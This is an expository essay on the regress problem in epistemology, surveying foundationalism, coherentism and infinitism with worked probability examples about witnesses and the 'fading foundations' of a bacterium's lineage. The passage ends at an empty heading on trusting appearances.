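# Beliefs held without justification, and their part in reasoning about AI risk

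## What justification is, and why reasons seem to run out

One of the oldest problems in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, is that reasons seem to run out. Most beliefs rest on other beliefs, and a person who has to give the reason behind each reason soon has none left to give. Some philosophers hold that the beliefs that remain are unjustified, others that something other than a further belief justifies them, and others that the demand for justification does not apply to them. The problem also matters in disputes about the risks of artificial intelligence, because two people who have read the same evidence may have taken different things for granted before reading it.

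Bertrand Russell's *On Induction* (1912), a chapter of his introduction to philosophy, asks why we believe the sun will rise tomorrow. One answer is that it has always risen. If asked why that should continue, we can say that the earth is a freely rotating body, and such a body keeps turning unless something outside interferes. But our reason for thinking the laws of motion will still hold tomorrow is that they have held so far. This reason has more evidence behind it than the first, since the laws of motion cover countless cases besides sunrises, but it is still a record of the past. We then need a reason to think the past is any guide to the future. Someone might reply that it always has been, because what used to be the future turned out to resemble the past. Russell responds that we have experience only of "past futures", and the doubt is about future ones.

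After four questions, the reasons end at what Russell calls the principle of induction, which says that the more often two things have occurred together, and never apart, the more probable it is that they will occur together next time. He argues that experience cannot prove this principle, because any argument from examined cases to unexamined ones already uses it. He says we must either accept it "on the ground of its intrinsic evidence" or give up all justification for our expectations. In a later chapter, *On Intuitive Knowledge*, he imagines an "insistent Socrates" who keeps demanding a reason for every reason. He concludes that we would before long reach a point where no further reason can be found, even in theory.

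When a person's reasons seem to run out, they are left with *starting assumptions*, which are the things they reason from without having supported them by argument or evidence. A starting assumption may or may not be justified.

### Belief and justification

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has toward whatever she regards as true. The word doesn't imply doubt, as it does in "I believe the shop is open". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can also believe something without thinking about it. Few people have ever considered whether the laws of motion will last until the morning, yet nearly everyone would agree that they will if asked. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe such beliefs as tacit, meaning that the person has never considered the claim but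 could easily derive it from things she does believe. Many starting assumptions are probably tacit, which is one reason they surprise the people who hold them.

Belief also comes in degrees. A *degree of belief*, or credence, is a number between 0 (certainty that a claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Mandelbaum and Ballarini report that it is an open question whether plain belief is just a sufficiently high credence. If belief required a credence of exactly 1, on Russell's account nobody ought to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, because the probability that it will can get arbitrarily close to certainty but never reach it. We can ask for someone's reason for a credence just as we can for a belief. A forecaster who gives rain a credence of 0.7 may or may not have a weather model to support that number.

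*Justification* is what makes a belief reasonable to hold as a belief about what is true. Interest in it goes back at least to Plato's *Meno*. Todd Long recounts in *Epistemic Justification* that Socrates asks there what more a true belief needs to be knowledge. Philosophers don't agree on what justification consists in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* lists views on which a justified belief is one that is more likely to be true, more likely to be knowledge, or responsibly formed.

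Justification and truth don't always go together. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, imagine a man whose phobia makes him believe there is a poisonous snake under his bed. Unknown to him, a snake has escaped from the zoo and settled there. His belief is true, but he has no good reason for it. By contrast, a physicist in the late 1700s who followed Newton's arguments and found that every colleague agreed would have been thoroughly justified in accepting a theory that Einstein later showed to be wrong.

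The phrase "as a belief about what is true" excludes practical reasons for holding a belief. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe research in which smokers received cigarettes with or without nicotine and were told, correctly or not, which kind they had. Believing they were getting nicotine reduced their cravings more than actually getting it. A smoker trying to cope with a craving therefore has a practical reason to believe that her cigarette contains nicotine, but the benefit of believing this, however large, does not justify the belief.

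Being justified in a belief is different from showing that one is justified, which some people do better than others. Alvin Goldman, in *What Is Justified Belief?*, notes that philosophers often assume anyone with a justified belief knows what the justification is and can state it. Russell's example makes that doubtful. Hardly anyone asks what reason there is to think that dinner is not poisoned, and if there was once a reason, most of us have forgotten it or never had it consciously in mind. Russell thinks we are usually justified all the same. So when someone in the sunrise conversation falls silent at the fourth "why?", her silence is evidence about what she can say, and only indirect evidence about whether her belief is reasonable.

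"Why do you believe that?" is ambiguous in another way. The person asking may want to know how someone came to hold a belief, or what grounds they would now give for it. *Circular Reasoning*, an essay by Abram Demski on the forum LessWrong, describes a philosophy student who first accepted presentism (the view that only the present exists) because it felt similar to other things he believed. His adviser told him that this was not a very good reason. Demski imagines the adviser then giving him better ones, which would change the student's justification for his belief but not what originally caused it.

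### Four meanings of "without justification"

People say that everyone holds some beliefs without justification, and they often present this as a discovery. Whether it is a discovery depends on which of four things they mean.

People who call a belief unjustified may mean that there is no conclusive proof of it. The belief that the sun will rise tomorrow is unjustified in this sense. Russell describes a chicken whose feeder comes every day of its life and finally wrings its neck, and no number of past sunrises rules out a similar surprise. But almost everything anyone believes about the world outside mathematics and logic lacks conclusive proof, so calling a belief unjustified in this sense is nearly trivial. It is also a poor use of the word. Most philosophers now accept that a person can be justified in believing something false, as physicists once were in believing Newton's theory, so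 justification cannot require proof. Russell therefore asks only for some reason to think the sunrise is likely.

People who say a belief has no justification may mean that no argument supports it. Someone with a headache believes that she has a headache, but she did not infer this from anything and would be puzzled if asked for her premises. She does have the headache itself to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* reports James Pryor's view that examples like this are the best evidence that some beliefs are justified without support from others. Many philosophers agree. Others reply that even this belief is justified by how well it fits with the rest of what she believes. It is hard to deny that everyone has beliefs without arguments behind them, but the two camps dispute whether those beliefs are therefore unjustified.

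The complaint may instead be that there is *no evidence of any kind*. In the same encyclopedia entry, a speaker announces that Fred will die soon because Fred has cancer. Asked how he knows about the cancer, he says it is a hunch. He has no test result, symptom or even rumour to go on. His belief about the cancer seems unjustified, and once we learn that it is a hunch, we stop taking his prediction of Fred's death seriously too. A much broader and contested claim is that the principle of induction and our trust in memory are ultimately hunches that everybody happens to share.

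The last possibility is that the belief is not the sort of thing that can be justified. Aristotle complained of people who "seek a reason for that for which no reason can be given", in a passage that Atkinson and Peijnenburg quote. He thought that we know the starting points of demonstration in some other way. Philosophers who follow Ludwig Wittgenstein go further, and hold that inquiry depends on certain certainties, called hinge commitments, that evidence does not support. For example, a historian dating a charter takes it for granted that the earth existed in the Middle Ages. Any document she offered as evidence of this would count as medieval only if the earth had existed then. On this view, her certainty is neither justified nor unjustified. Many philosophers disagree, and think that we have very good evidence for such certainties.

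These meanings are easy to confuse. Someone who shows that an opponent lacks conclusive proof has shown very little, and he still needs an argument that a belief without such proof is only a hunch.

### The regress of reasons

The classic statement of the problem comes from Sextus Empiricus, a physician who probably lived in the second or third century and is the main surviving source for Pyrrhonian scepticism. Most modern sceptics question whether we can have knowledge, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* points out that the Pyrrhonists questioned whether belief is rational at all. They countered each argument with an equally strong one until they suspended judgement and, they hoped, felt calm.

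In the *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus sets out five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead to this suspension. He credits them to "the later Sceptics"; Diogenes Laertius, a third-century biographer, connected them with Agrippa, about whom almost nothing else is known. Two of the modes raise a doubt by pointing out that people disagree endlessly about the matter and that things appear differently to different perceivers (a sound that is soft to a person may be loud to a dog). The other three, together called *Agrippa's trilemma*, are used against anyone who tries to settle the doubt by giving a reason. If each reason is supported by another, the series never ends, so there is no point from which to establish anything. If a reason relies on the claim it is meant to support, the reasoning is circular. If the speaker stops giving reasons, he is relying on a "hypothesis", something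 he claims to assume without proof.

Sextus gives the most attention to stopping, which looks like the sensible course, and he raises three objections to it. First, anyone who may assume a thing without proof must allow his opponent to assume the opposite, which is then just as credible. Second, if the assumption is true, putting it forward without proof only makes it suspect, and if it is false, everything built on it is unsound. Third, if assuming things helps to prove them, we might as well assume the conclusion itself. Atkinson and Peijnenburg add a modern version, in which we ask the speaker why he stopped at this reason and not at another. If he can answer, he has given another reason and so has not stopped. If he cannot, the stopping place is arbitrary.

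This *regress of reasons* can be written as a numbered argument. The version here follows Demski's closely, except that he counts a circle of reasons as one kind of infinite regress, while this version separates the two because the distinction helps.

1. A person may hold a belief, or reason from it, only if it is justified.
2. Only a belief can justify a belief.
3. So behind every justified belief there is a chain of beliefs that never stops. Either it comes back to a belief already in the chain, or it goes on forever without repeating.
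4. A chain that comes back to one of its own members justifies nothing.
5. A chain that goes on forever justifies nothing.
6. So no belief is justified, and nobody may hold any.

Steps 3 and 6 follow from the others, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find something wrong with 1, 2, 4 or 5. Each of these has some support. The requirement that we reason only from justified beliefs draws on cases like Fred's, in which a prediction based on a hunch is no better than the hunch. The claim that only beliefs justify beliefs, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the inferential assumption, reflects how people normally give reasons, which is by stating something else they believe. The case against endless chains is that finite beings cannot finish an infinite piece of reasoning.

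Demski points out that a circular argument, from A to A, is logically valid, so its fault cannot be a logical one. His example is Bob, who believes in God because the Bible tells him to, and believes the Bible because God inspired it. Demski thinks Alice should challenge Bob's premises rather than the circularity of his reasoning. He even counts the circle as slight evidence in Bob's favour, because Bob's beliefs might have contradicted one another and did not. He concedes in a note, though, that this evidence does not depend on the circularity, since any line of reasoning through Bob's beliefs that might have exposed a contradiction would provide as much. He also warns against going round the circle repeatedly and counting the same evidence each time. The usual objection to circular arguments still holds, because it concerns justification and not validity. Bob's circle starts from the belief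 it is meant to justify, so it works only if that belief is already justified, in which case he does not need it.

The sunrise conversation is an instance of a stronger form of the argument. Everyone in it accepted that the sun had risen every day so far, and the questions were all about the connection between that record and tomorrow. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on foundationalism calls the principle of inferential justification, a person who believes one thing on the basis of another needs justification both for the evidence and for the belief that it makes the conclusion probable. The entry's example is a palm reader who predicts an early death from a short "lifeline". Even if the line is short, he has no reason to think that lines on palms are related to length of life. If every such connection needs its own justification, and the connection behind that one does too,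 then a single belief requires infinitely many infinitely long chains of justification.

Many philosophers find this second requirement much too strong. They say its defenders confuse a justified belief that the sun will rise with a justified belief that the first belief is justified. If they are right, a child who has never thought about induction can reasonably expect the sun to rise tomorrow, and she doesn't need what Russell's questioner asks for.

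### Five ways to answer it

Demski lists five responses and holds that everyone has to accept at least one of them. The first four each reject one premise of the numbered argument, and the fifth accepts its conclusion.

| Response | What it does to the argument | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Some beliefs need no justification | Rejects 1 | Hinge theorists: inquiry relies on certainties that are not open to justification |
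| Some justifications do not rest on beliefs | Rejects 2 | Foundationalists: experience, self-evidence or a reliable faculty justifies certain *basic beliefs*, which support the rest |
| Some chains of justification may be circular | Rejects 4 | Coherentists: beliefs are justified by fitting together in a system |
| Some chains of justification may be endless | Rejects 5 | Infinitists: a further reason is always available, and that is no defect |
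| No beliefs are permissible | Accepts 6 | Sceptics: suspend judgement |

The table simplifies the debate. Hinge theorists are not on Demski's list of schools, and he allows that a foundationalist might say either that basic beliefs need no justification or that they get it from something other than a belief. Sextus classed both positions as hypothesis, but they seem different. Sextus's reply, that the opposite assumption deserves equal credit, is strongest against someone who has merely assumed something. It seems weaker against a woman with a headache, since she has little reason to give equal credit to the hypothesis that her head feels fine.

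Many coherentists would also object to their row. They say that justification belongs primarily to a whole body of beliefs and does not pass along a chain at all, circular or otherwise. The sceptics' row also needs qualifying, because a consistent Pyrrhonist suspends judgement even on whether any beliefs are permissible. Asserting that none are would give him one more belief to defend. He goes on living by appearances and custom, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg note that he is free to act on a neighbour's warning that there is a snake in the bedroom.

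Foundationalists use the same argument but add the premise that at least some beliefs are justified. They still rule out circular and endless chains of reasons, so they conclude that some beliefs must have justification that comes from no other belief. The regress argument cannot decide between them and the sceptic, because it shows only that its premises are inconsistent with the existence of justified beliefs. The Stanford entry on foundationalism acknowledges that the most radical sceptics would reject the added premise.

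These responses can be combined. Demski favours foundherentism, in which some beliefs are more fundamental than others, but even the fundamental ones remain open to question and draw some of their support from the beliefs that rest on them. He makes an exception for mathematics, where axioms can go without justification because mathematicians work out what follows *if* the axioms hold, and people who apply the results check whether the axioms hold. Outside mathematics, he says, we want all our beliefs to be open to re-examination, including the ones we reason from.

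## Views without starting points: coherence and endless chains of reasons

Coherentists think that beliefs justify one another by fitting together, and infinitists think that there is always a further reason. Both deny that justified beliefs must rest on a special set of starting points. If either group is right, the last reason a person can think of may still be justified.

### Justification by fitting together

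The crudest form of coherentism allows circles of reasons, in which A supports B, B supports C, and C supports A. *Lecture 17* (2025), a handout from a Harvard epistemology course, calls this linear coherentism. The view has the same problem as Bob's argument from the Bible.

Laurence BonJour defended a better version in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). On his account, a whole system of beliefs is justified by being coherent enough, and a single belief is justified by belonging to such a system, so the regress never starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* adds the correction that the belief must also cohere with the rest of the system. Membership alone shouldn't justify the one belief that doesn't fit an otherwise very coherent system.

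Coherence has to mean more than consistency, because unrelated beliefs can be consistent. C. I. Lewis, an American philosopher whose 1946 book shaped most later work on the subject, called a set of claims congruent if each is more probable given all the others. The encyclopedia's example is three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. No two of these logically imply the third, but each makes the others more likely.

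On BonJour's account, a coherent system must be logically consistent and should not contain beliefs that are improbable given the rest. It becomes more coherent as the inferential connections among its beliefs grow in number and strength, and less coherent if it splits into unconnected groups or contains unexplained anomalies. He says little about how to weigh these criteria against each other, so they don't tell us whether a theory that connects a great many facts but leaves an anomaly is more coherent than one that connects fewer and leaves none.

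### Coherent systems that are false

A well-plotted detective novel is coherent. If someone believed all of it and nothing else, his beliefs would support one another but have nothing to do with the world. The *isolation objection* is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it seems to give no reason to think that the beliefs match anything outside them. The *alternative systems objection* is that incompatible sets of beliefs can be equally coherent. A second novelist could write an equally coherent book in which somebody else committed the murder, and if coherence were enough for justification, a person who believed either book would be justified.

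BonJour could not dismiss this by saying that justification has nothing to do with truth, because he requires any theory of justification to give some reason for thinking that people who follow it will probably arrive at truth (quoted in Hauptli 2013, *Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*).

His reply relies on what he calls cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which occur to us without our inferring them, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. Under his Observation Requirement, a system must treat a reasonable variety of these as reliable. This is a problem for the person who believes the novel, because he acquires beliefs that don't fit the plot whenever he looks out of the window. BonJour argued that if a system keeps taking in such beliefs and stays coherent over a long period, the best explanation is that it is roughly true, since few of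 the imaginable alternative systems would stay coherent for that long.

Susan Haack, in *Coherentism Discomposed* (1992), objects that the requirement is ambiguous. It may demand only that the system contain beliefs *about* which observations are reliable. A coherentist can accept that, but a system could meet the demand without experience having contributed anything to it. Or it may demand that experience actually supply some of the beliefs, in which case something other than coherence is helping to justify them. I find this hard to answer on BonJour's behalf,

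 and he eventually stopped trying. He moved away from coherentism during the 1990s and went on to defend a form of foundationalism. In a later exchange, Haack welcomed his concession that coherentism fails, and for the reason she had pressed: it cannot make experience relevant to the justification of beliefs about the world.

### Two witnesses

Coherentists have another argument, which Lewis introduced and BonJour adopted. Witnesses who are not very reliable can establish a story by agreeing on it, provided they have not conferred. Perhaps agreement among beliefs can justify them in the same way, even if each has little credibility alone.

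Suppose two witnesses each say whether John was at the crime scene, and before hearing them we put the probability that he was there at 0.5. Each witness is right 60% of the time, and neither's answer influences the other's. If John was there, the chance that both say so is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If he wasn't, the chance that both wrongly say he was is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Once both have said he was there, the probability that he was is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. One witness would have raised it only to 0.6, while ten who agreed would raise it to about 0.98.

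Now suppose each witness is right 50% of the time. The probability that both say John was there is 0.25 whether or not he was, so their agreement leaves the probability that he was there at 0.5. Agreement among ten such witnesses, or a thousand, wouldn't change it either.

Lewis thought that witnesses' agreement can support a claim only if each report has some credibility of its own, however slight. BonJour replied that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", provided the witnesses are independent. Michael Huemer in 1997, and Erik Olsson more generally in 2002, proved that Lewis was right on the standard reading of the terms. If each report alone leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, each is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If the reports are also independent of each other both when the claim is true and when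 it is false, the probability of getting both is the product of their separate probabilities. That product is the same in either case, so the agreement is no evidence for or against the claim.

BonJour's mistake is easy to make because witnesses who seem worthless can still be useful. Suppose two people each report a three-digit number from the plate of a getaway car. All thousand numbers were equally likely beforehand, and each witness gets such numbers right one time in ten and otherwise names one of the other 999 at random. A single report is then 90% likely to be wrong. Yet if both name the same number, it is about 92% likely to be right, since two mistaken witnesses would rarely name the same wrong number. Each witness is still right a hundred times as often as someone guessing. If both were only guessing, the number they agreed on would still have one chance in a thousand of being right.

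Huemer no longer claims that his argument refutes coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he proposes a different account of what it means for a lone report to have no credibility, namely that the claim's probability doesn't change if one witness asserts it *and the other does not*. For independence, he requires only that once the first witness has asserted the claim, the second is more likely to agree if it is true than if it is false. Under these conditions, agreement between the witnesses can raise the claim's probability.

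But the witnesses who are right 60% of the time already meet Huemer's conditions. If one says that John was there and the other says he wasn't, their reports cancel out and the probability stays at 0.5. Lewis would point out that each of these witnesses has some credibility. This is true in general under Huemer's conditions. If a report provides some support when the other witness agrees and none when he doesn't, it must provide a little support before we hear from him, as long as he might agree. Huemer has shown that a coherentist can state her view without contradicting probability theory, but he hasn't shown that agreement can create support when the individual reports provide none. He still finds coherentism implausible.

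A more promising defence is to give up BonJour's claim. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, argues that coherentists can accept that a belief has individual credibility and deny only that it can be justified without support from other beliefs. A person's memories might be right more often than chance even though she isn't justified in trusting any of them until she sees how they fit together. This seems right, but it means that coherence relies on credibility it did not produce. The coherentist then has to explain why the accuracy of her memory, which she may know nothing about, plays no part in justifying what she remembers.

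Granting the witnesses some credibility doesn't remove every difficulty. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that no measure of coherence guarantees that, other things being equal, a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. They found pairs of three-claim sets in which one set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other is more likely if they are more reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, it is less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 using only two witnesses who report the same thing.

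These theorems depend on what "other things being equal" covers, and they assume that the content of the reports alone determines coherence. Huemer rejects that assumption because one witness who repeats himself produces the same content as two independent witnesses who agree, but only the two witnesses give us more evidence. He would also hold fixed the initial probability of each separate claim, which blocks the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if we hold enough things fixed, coherence will go with truth by definition. It also reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which higher coherence usually came with higher probability, on almost every established measure of coherence. So trusting the more coherent story is a good rule of thumb for a detective whose witnesses do better than guessing.

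### Reasons without end

Peter Klein, the best-known defender of infinitism, thinks that BonJour's theory has a stopping point after all. On that theory, each belief is justified because it belongs to a coherent system. We can ask whether such beliefs are likely to be true, and until someone answers, accepting the system seems arbitrary. In *Infinitism*, Klein therefore calls this kind of coherentism "one-step foundationalism".

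Klein asks ordinary foundationalists the same question. Suppose someone stops at a belief because it has some special feature, such as coming from perception. Does that feature make the belief more likely to be true? If she says no, or that she doesn't know, her right to rely on the belief is in doubt. If she says yes, she has given a further reason and the regress has continued. Klein imagines a "Wednesday foundationalist", who holds that any belief formed on a Wednesday is justified. Nobody accepts this view, and Klein thinks that is because nobody has a reason to suppose that beliefs formed on a Wednesday are more accurate than those formed on a Friday.

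The obvious reply is that a belief can be justified even if the believer cannot show that it is. Klein partly agrees. He distinguishes *propositional justification*, which a claim has for a person when suitable reasons are available to her, from *doxastic justification*, which her belief in the claim has when she has used those reasons. A claim can be justified for her even if the further claim that it is justified is not. But he thinks that once the question of whether it is justified has come up, she needs an answer for her belief to be the most valuable kind of knowledge. Fumerton, in *Infinitism*, concedes that this may be a good account of when a belief is *defensible*, but denies that it explains when a belief is justified. The example of a child who sees a dog but cannot answer any questions about perception supports Fumerton's view.

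The most familiar complaint about infinitism is the *finite-mind objection* that human beings cannot work through infinitely many reasons. Klein (2006), in *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning*, notes that BonJour thought this enough to dismiss the view while admitting that it was hard to state in an airtight way. Klein answers with his distinction between a claim's being justified and a person's being justified in believing it. A claim is justified only if an endless chain of reasons is available for it, but nobody has to go through the whole chain. A person's believing becomes better justified with each reason she gives, and she knows the claim when she has given enough. How many reasons are enough depends on the context, including which doubts people have seriously raised, and Klein admits that he has not worked out what counts as enough.

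Even having infinitely many reasons available may be a demanding requirement. Finite people do have endless tacit beliefs of a sort, since anyone who can count is ready to agree that 3 is greater than 2, that 4 is greater than 2, and so on. But one rule easily generates all of those beliefs, and it is not obvious that our reasons for trusting a memory continue in any such way. Huemer suspects that to have infinitely many available reasons, a person would need an infinite quantity of a kind that nothing can have.

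Klein also has to explain where justification comes from if each reason depends on another. He says that reasoning can create justification as well as pass it on, so giving a reason for a belief provides some justification even if the reason has none yet. This is hard to believe in the case of the man who predicted Fred's death from cancer but had only a hunch that Fred had cancer. On Klein's view, the prediction gains a little justification when the man cites the cancer, though not enough for knowledge. Most people would say that it gains none. Klein could make the weaker claim that answering further questions improves a belief's standing, but *Infinitism* (2024), an article in *Synthese*, argues that foundationalists and coherentists can both accommodate this point, so it gives no reason to prefer infinitism.

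### A chain with no first link

One mathematical argument for endless chains doesn't depend on Klein's view of reasoning. It comes from an old dispute over Lewis's mistaken claim that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Lewis thought that if each claim is only probable given the next, we should multiply the probabilities, and that an endless product of this kind would come to zero. For example, a hundred links of 0.99 multiply to about 0.37, and a thousand to less than 0.0001. Bertrand Russell independently made the same argument in 1948. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote to him pointing out a mistake, which Russell conceded within a month but Lewis never did.

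The mistake is to forget that a claim may be true even if the reason offered for it is false. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, illustrate this with a bacterium called Barbara. Experiments have shown that a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it, and 0.04 if its mother did not. Call these numbers *a* and *b*. The probability that Barbara has the trait is then

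P(Barbara) = *a* × P(mother) + *b* × (1 − P(mother)).

Lewis left out everything after the plus sign. The mother's probability depends on the grandmother's in the same way, and so on back. The chain settles at a probability *x* that stays the same from one generation to the next, so *x* = *ax* + *b*(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*). With these numbers, *x* is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8.

The distance from 0.8 shrinks by a factor of *a* − *b*, here 0.95, at every link. It therefore matters less and less what we assume about the earliest ancestor:

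| Generations between Barbara and the earliest ancestor | Barbara's probability if the ancestor's is 0.7 | Barbara's probability if the ancestor's is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.710 | 0.935 |
| 10 | 0.743 | 0.885 |
| 50 | 0.793 | 0.811 |
| 100 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| No earliest ancestor | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations". It also happens in most chains whose numbers vary from link to link. The exceptions are chains in which, further back, *a* approaches 1 and *b* approaches 0 very quickly, so that each claim comes close to being true exactly when the next one is. In the extreme case, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, every claim in the chain has the same probability, and without a first link nothing determines what that probability is. Sextus's complaint that an endless series gives us no point from which to establish anything still applies to that sort of chain.

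For the others, the mathematics settles a question philosophers had long argued about. An endless chain of merely probable support can give its conclusion a definite probability above zero, even though the chain has no starting point. The mathematics also helps with the problem that our minds are finite, since we can stop after a hundred links knowing that anything further back would hardly change the answer.

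It gives less support to Klein than one might expect. He says that each new reason adds justification, but in the right-hand column of the table a longer chain *lowers* the probability that Barbara has the trait, from 0.935 towards 0.8. As the chain grows, the answer depends less on the assumption at the far end. A probability of 0.8 is also not the same as a justified belief. Atkinson and Peijnenburg treat probabilistic support as necessary but not sufficient for justification. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* also objects that an infinite regress is not what justifies the beliefs in these examples, given the grounds on which people would actually hold them. Someone who believes that Barbara has the trait presumably does so because of the experiments and a short calculation, without having checked Barbara's ancestors.

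The values of *a* and *b* also come from the experiments, and the result depends entirely on them. If *b* were 0.02 instead of 0.04, the chain would settle at about 0.67. Atkinson and Peijnenburg take the two numbers as given in their general derivation, and in Barbara's case a laboratory measured them. But to use that measurement we have to trust the records and assume that untested bacteria resemble the ones in the sample, which is Russell's problem of induction again. We could try to support the numbers with further chains, but those would depend on numbers of their own. So we no longer have to assume anything about the earliest ancestor, but we still take the links between generations for granted.

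### How much either view escapes

Coherentists and infinitists have good replies to Sextus's demand that we either prove our starting point or give it up, but neither group has shown how to reason without starting assumptions. Whenever an infinitist stops talking, there is a last reason that she has not yet supported. She can reply that she could still support it, and that no particular belief has to be the one left unsupported. A coherentist can likewise defend her trust in her eyes by citing optics, and defend optics by citing what people have seen. Induction also raises the problem of whether that sort of loop can justify anything.

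It does not follow that everyone starts from something *unjustified*. That would also require that whatever a person has not supported with other beliefs has no justification. Roche's coherentist gives us one reason to doubt this, because her memories are somewhat accurate before she has checked them. But if she is entitled to count on their accuracy at all, something other than coherence has to explain why, and foundationalists have tried hardest to say what.

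## Basic beliefs: justified without support from other beliefs

Anna believes that she had coffee this morning. She remembers drinking it, and didn't infer it from a dirty cup or from her habits. If someone asks why she believes it, she can say that she remembers, but she may have no further reason. Sextus Empiricus would class her belief as a hypothesis. Foundationalists think it may be a *basic belief*, justified by something other than another belief, perhaps the memory itself.

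A basic belief doesn't have to be certain. If Anna's husband tells her that the coffee machine broke last night, she has a *defeater*, which is information that removes or weakens a belief's justification. Her belief is justified only as long as she has no defeater, but "I have no defeater" is not a premise she reasons from. A basic belief can even depend on another belief's existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that she believes it is raining. Her belief about her own mind is true only if she does believe it is raining, but the belief about the rain doesn't have to be justified.

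Foundationalists disagree about what justifies basic beliefs, and about whether Anna's belief is one of them.

### Foundations that cannot be wrong

Classical foundationalists, such as Descartes, accept only foundations that rule out error. They might define these as beliefs that nobody could hold falsely, such as "I exist" and "I have at least one belief". But this definition also admits lucky guesses. A mathematical theorem could not have been false, so believing one meets the definition even if the believer picked it at random from a list. Apart from such truths, too few beliefs meet the definition to support much else.

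It seems better to look for *grounds* that guarantee truth. If Anna's reason for believing that she has a headache is the headache itself, she can have that reason only if the belief is true. Russell held that we are directly aware of such things, and he called this awareness *acquaintance*. When Anna seems to remember this morning's coffee, she is acquainted only with that present experience, because the coffee is gone. A classical foundationalist therefore counts "I seem to remember having coffee" as basic, and expects her to infer from it that she had some.

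Richard Carrier, an atheist writer, defends this view in a blog essay. He holds that only beliefs about present, uninterpreted experience are properly basic, and that having a memory is such an experience. That the memory is accurate is a hypothesis, which we keep testing against our other experiences and memories. He admits that the tests rely on other memories, but replies that we can directly experience, in the present, how well everything fits together. But if Anna's memories are like the witnesses who are right only half the time, she learns nothing from their agreement. Carrier needs each memory to have a little credibility before the testing starts, and none of the beliefs he accepts as basic could provide it.

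Other classical foundationalists have the same difficulty. Anna can't deduce from her present experience that she ate breakfast, because deduction only draws out what the premises already contain. Her experience can at most make the breakfast probable. If she must also be justified in believing that memories of this sort make breakfasts probable, that belief needs a foundation too, and it isn't about her present experience. She might know it by reflection alone, as she knows that two and two make four, but few philosophers believe that anyone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that philosophers are dissatisfied with the classical view mainly because it threatens to lead to scepticism.

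Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion, objected in 1983 that the classical rule fails its own test. The rule is, roughly, that a belief is properly basic only if it is self-evident or incorrigible. A person can see that a self-evident claim is true just by understanding it, and an incorrigible belief is one she cannot get wrong because it is about her own state of mind. The rule doesn't seem self-evident, because many people understand it and reject it. It isn't incorrigible, because it is about reasonable belief in general and not about anyone's state of mind. So classical foundationalists may accept the rule only if they can derive it from beliefs that do pass, and Plantinga knew of no such derivation.

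This puts the burden of proof on people who use the rule to criticise others. It doesn't prove that the rule is false, since a rule can be true even if nobody is justified in accepting it. Carrier answers that the basic principles of belief are norms, which we adopt because of what we want, including for our plans to succeed and our expectations to come true. But he would have to learn from experience, much of it remembered, whether a norm serves those wants.

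Plantinga's simpler objection was that the rule also excludes obviously reasonable beliefs, such as his belief that he had eaten breakfast that morning.

### Whether raw experience can justify anything

Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea that experience simply gives us a foundation for knowledge. BonJour, while he was still a coherentist, turned the attack into a dilemma. If Anna's memory experience already includes a judgement that she drank coffee, it is the right sort of thing to support her belief, but the judgement needs justification as much as the belief does. Moser (1998) likewise says in *A posteriori* that a sensory experience that is itself a judgement needs its own evidence. If Anna's memory experience includes only an image of a warm cup and a bitter taste, the question of what justifies it doesn't arise. But an image that makes no claim fits yesterday's coffee, or imaginary coffee,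 as well as this morning's, so it is hard to see how it could be a reason to believe anything.

Classical foundationalists have replied mainly by defending beliefs about present sensations. Richard Fumerton agrees that awareness of a pain does not by itself justify the belief that one is in pain. He thinks a person has that justification when she is directly aware of the pain, of the thought that she is in pain, and of the match between the two. Direct awareness isn't a judgement, so it doesn't need justifying, but it can bear on whether the thought is true because the thought is one of the things she is aware of. Awareness of the match is important because without it Anna might look at something fuchsia and correctly believe that it looks fuchsia, but only by guessing, because she is bad at naming colours.

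Timothy McGrew relies instead on beliefs that point at an experience, such as "I am experiencing *this*". Anna can't form such a belief without having the experience, so the belief must be true. Critics object that it contains almost no information about what the experience is like, and so can support very few other beliefs. Neither proposal makes Anna's belief about coffee basic, because she can't compare her thought with an event that is over.

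A different reply does cover memory. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured them no longer believes they are unequal, but they still look unequal to her. This appearance represents the lines as unequal, as a judgement would, yet it would be odd to call it unjustified or to tell her to stop having it. So there seem to be mental states, left out of BonJour's dilemma, that represent the world as being a certain way and do not themselves need justification. But the illusion doesn't explain why such a state should give anyone a reason to believe what it represents.

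### Trusting how things seem

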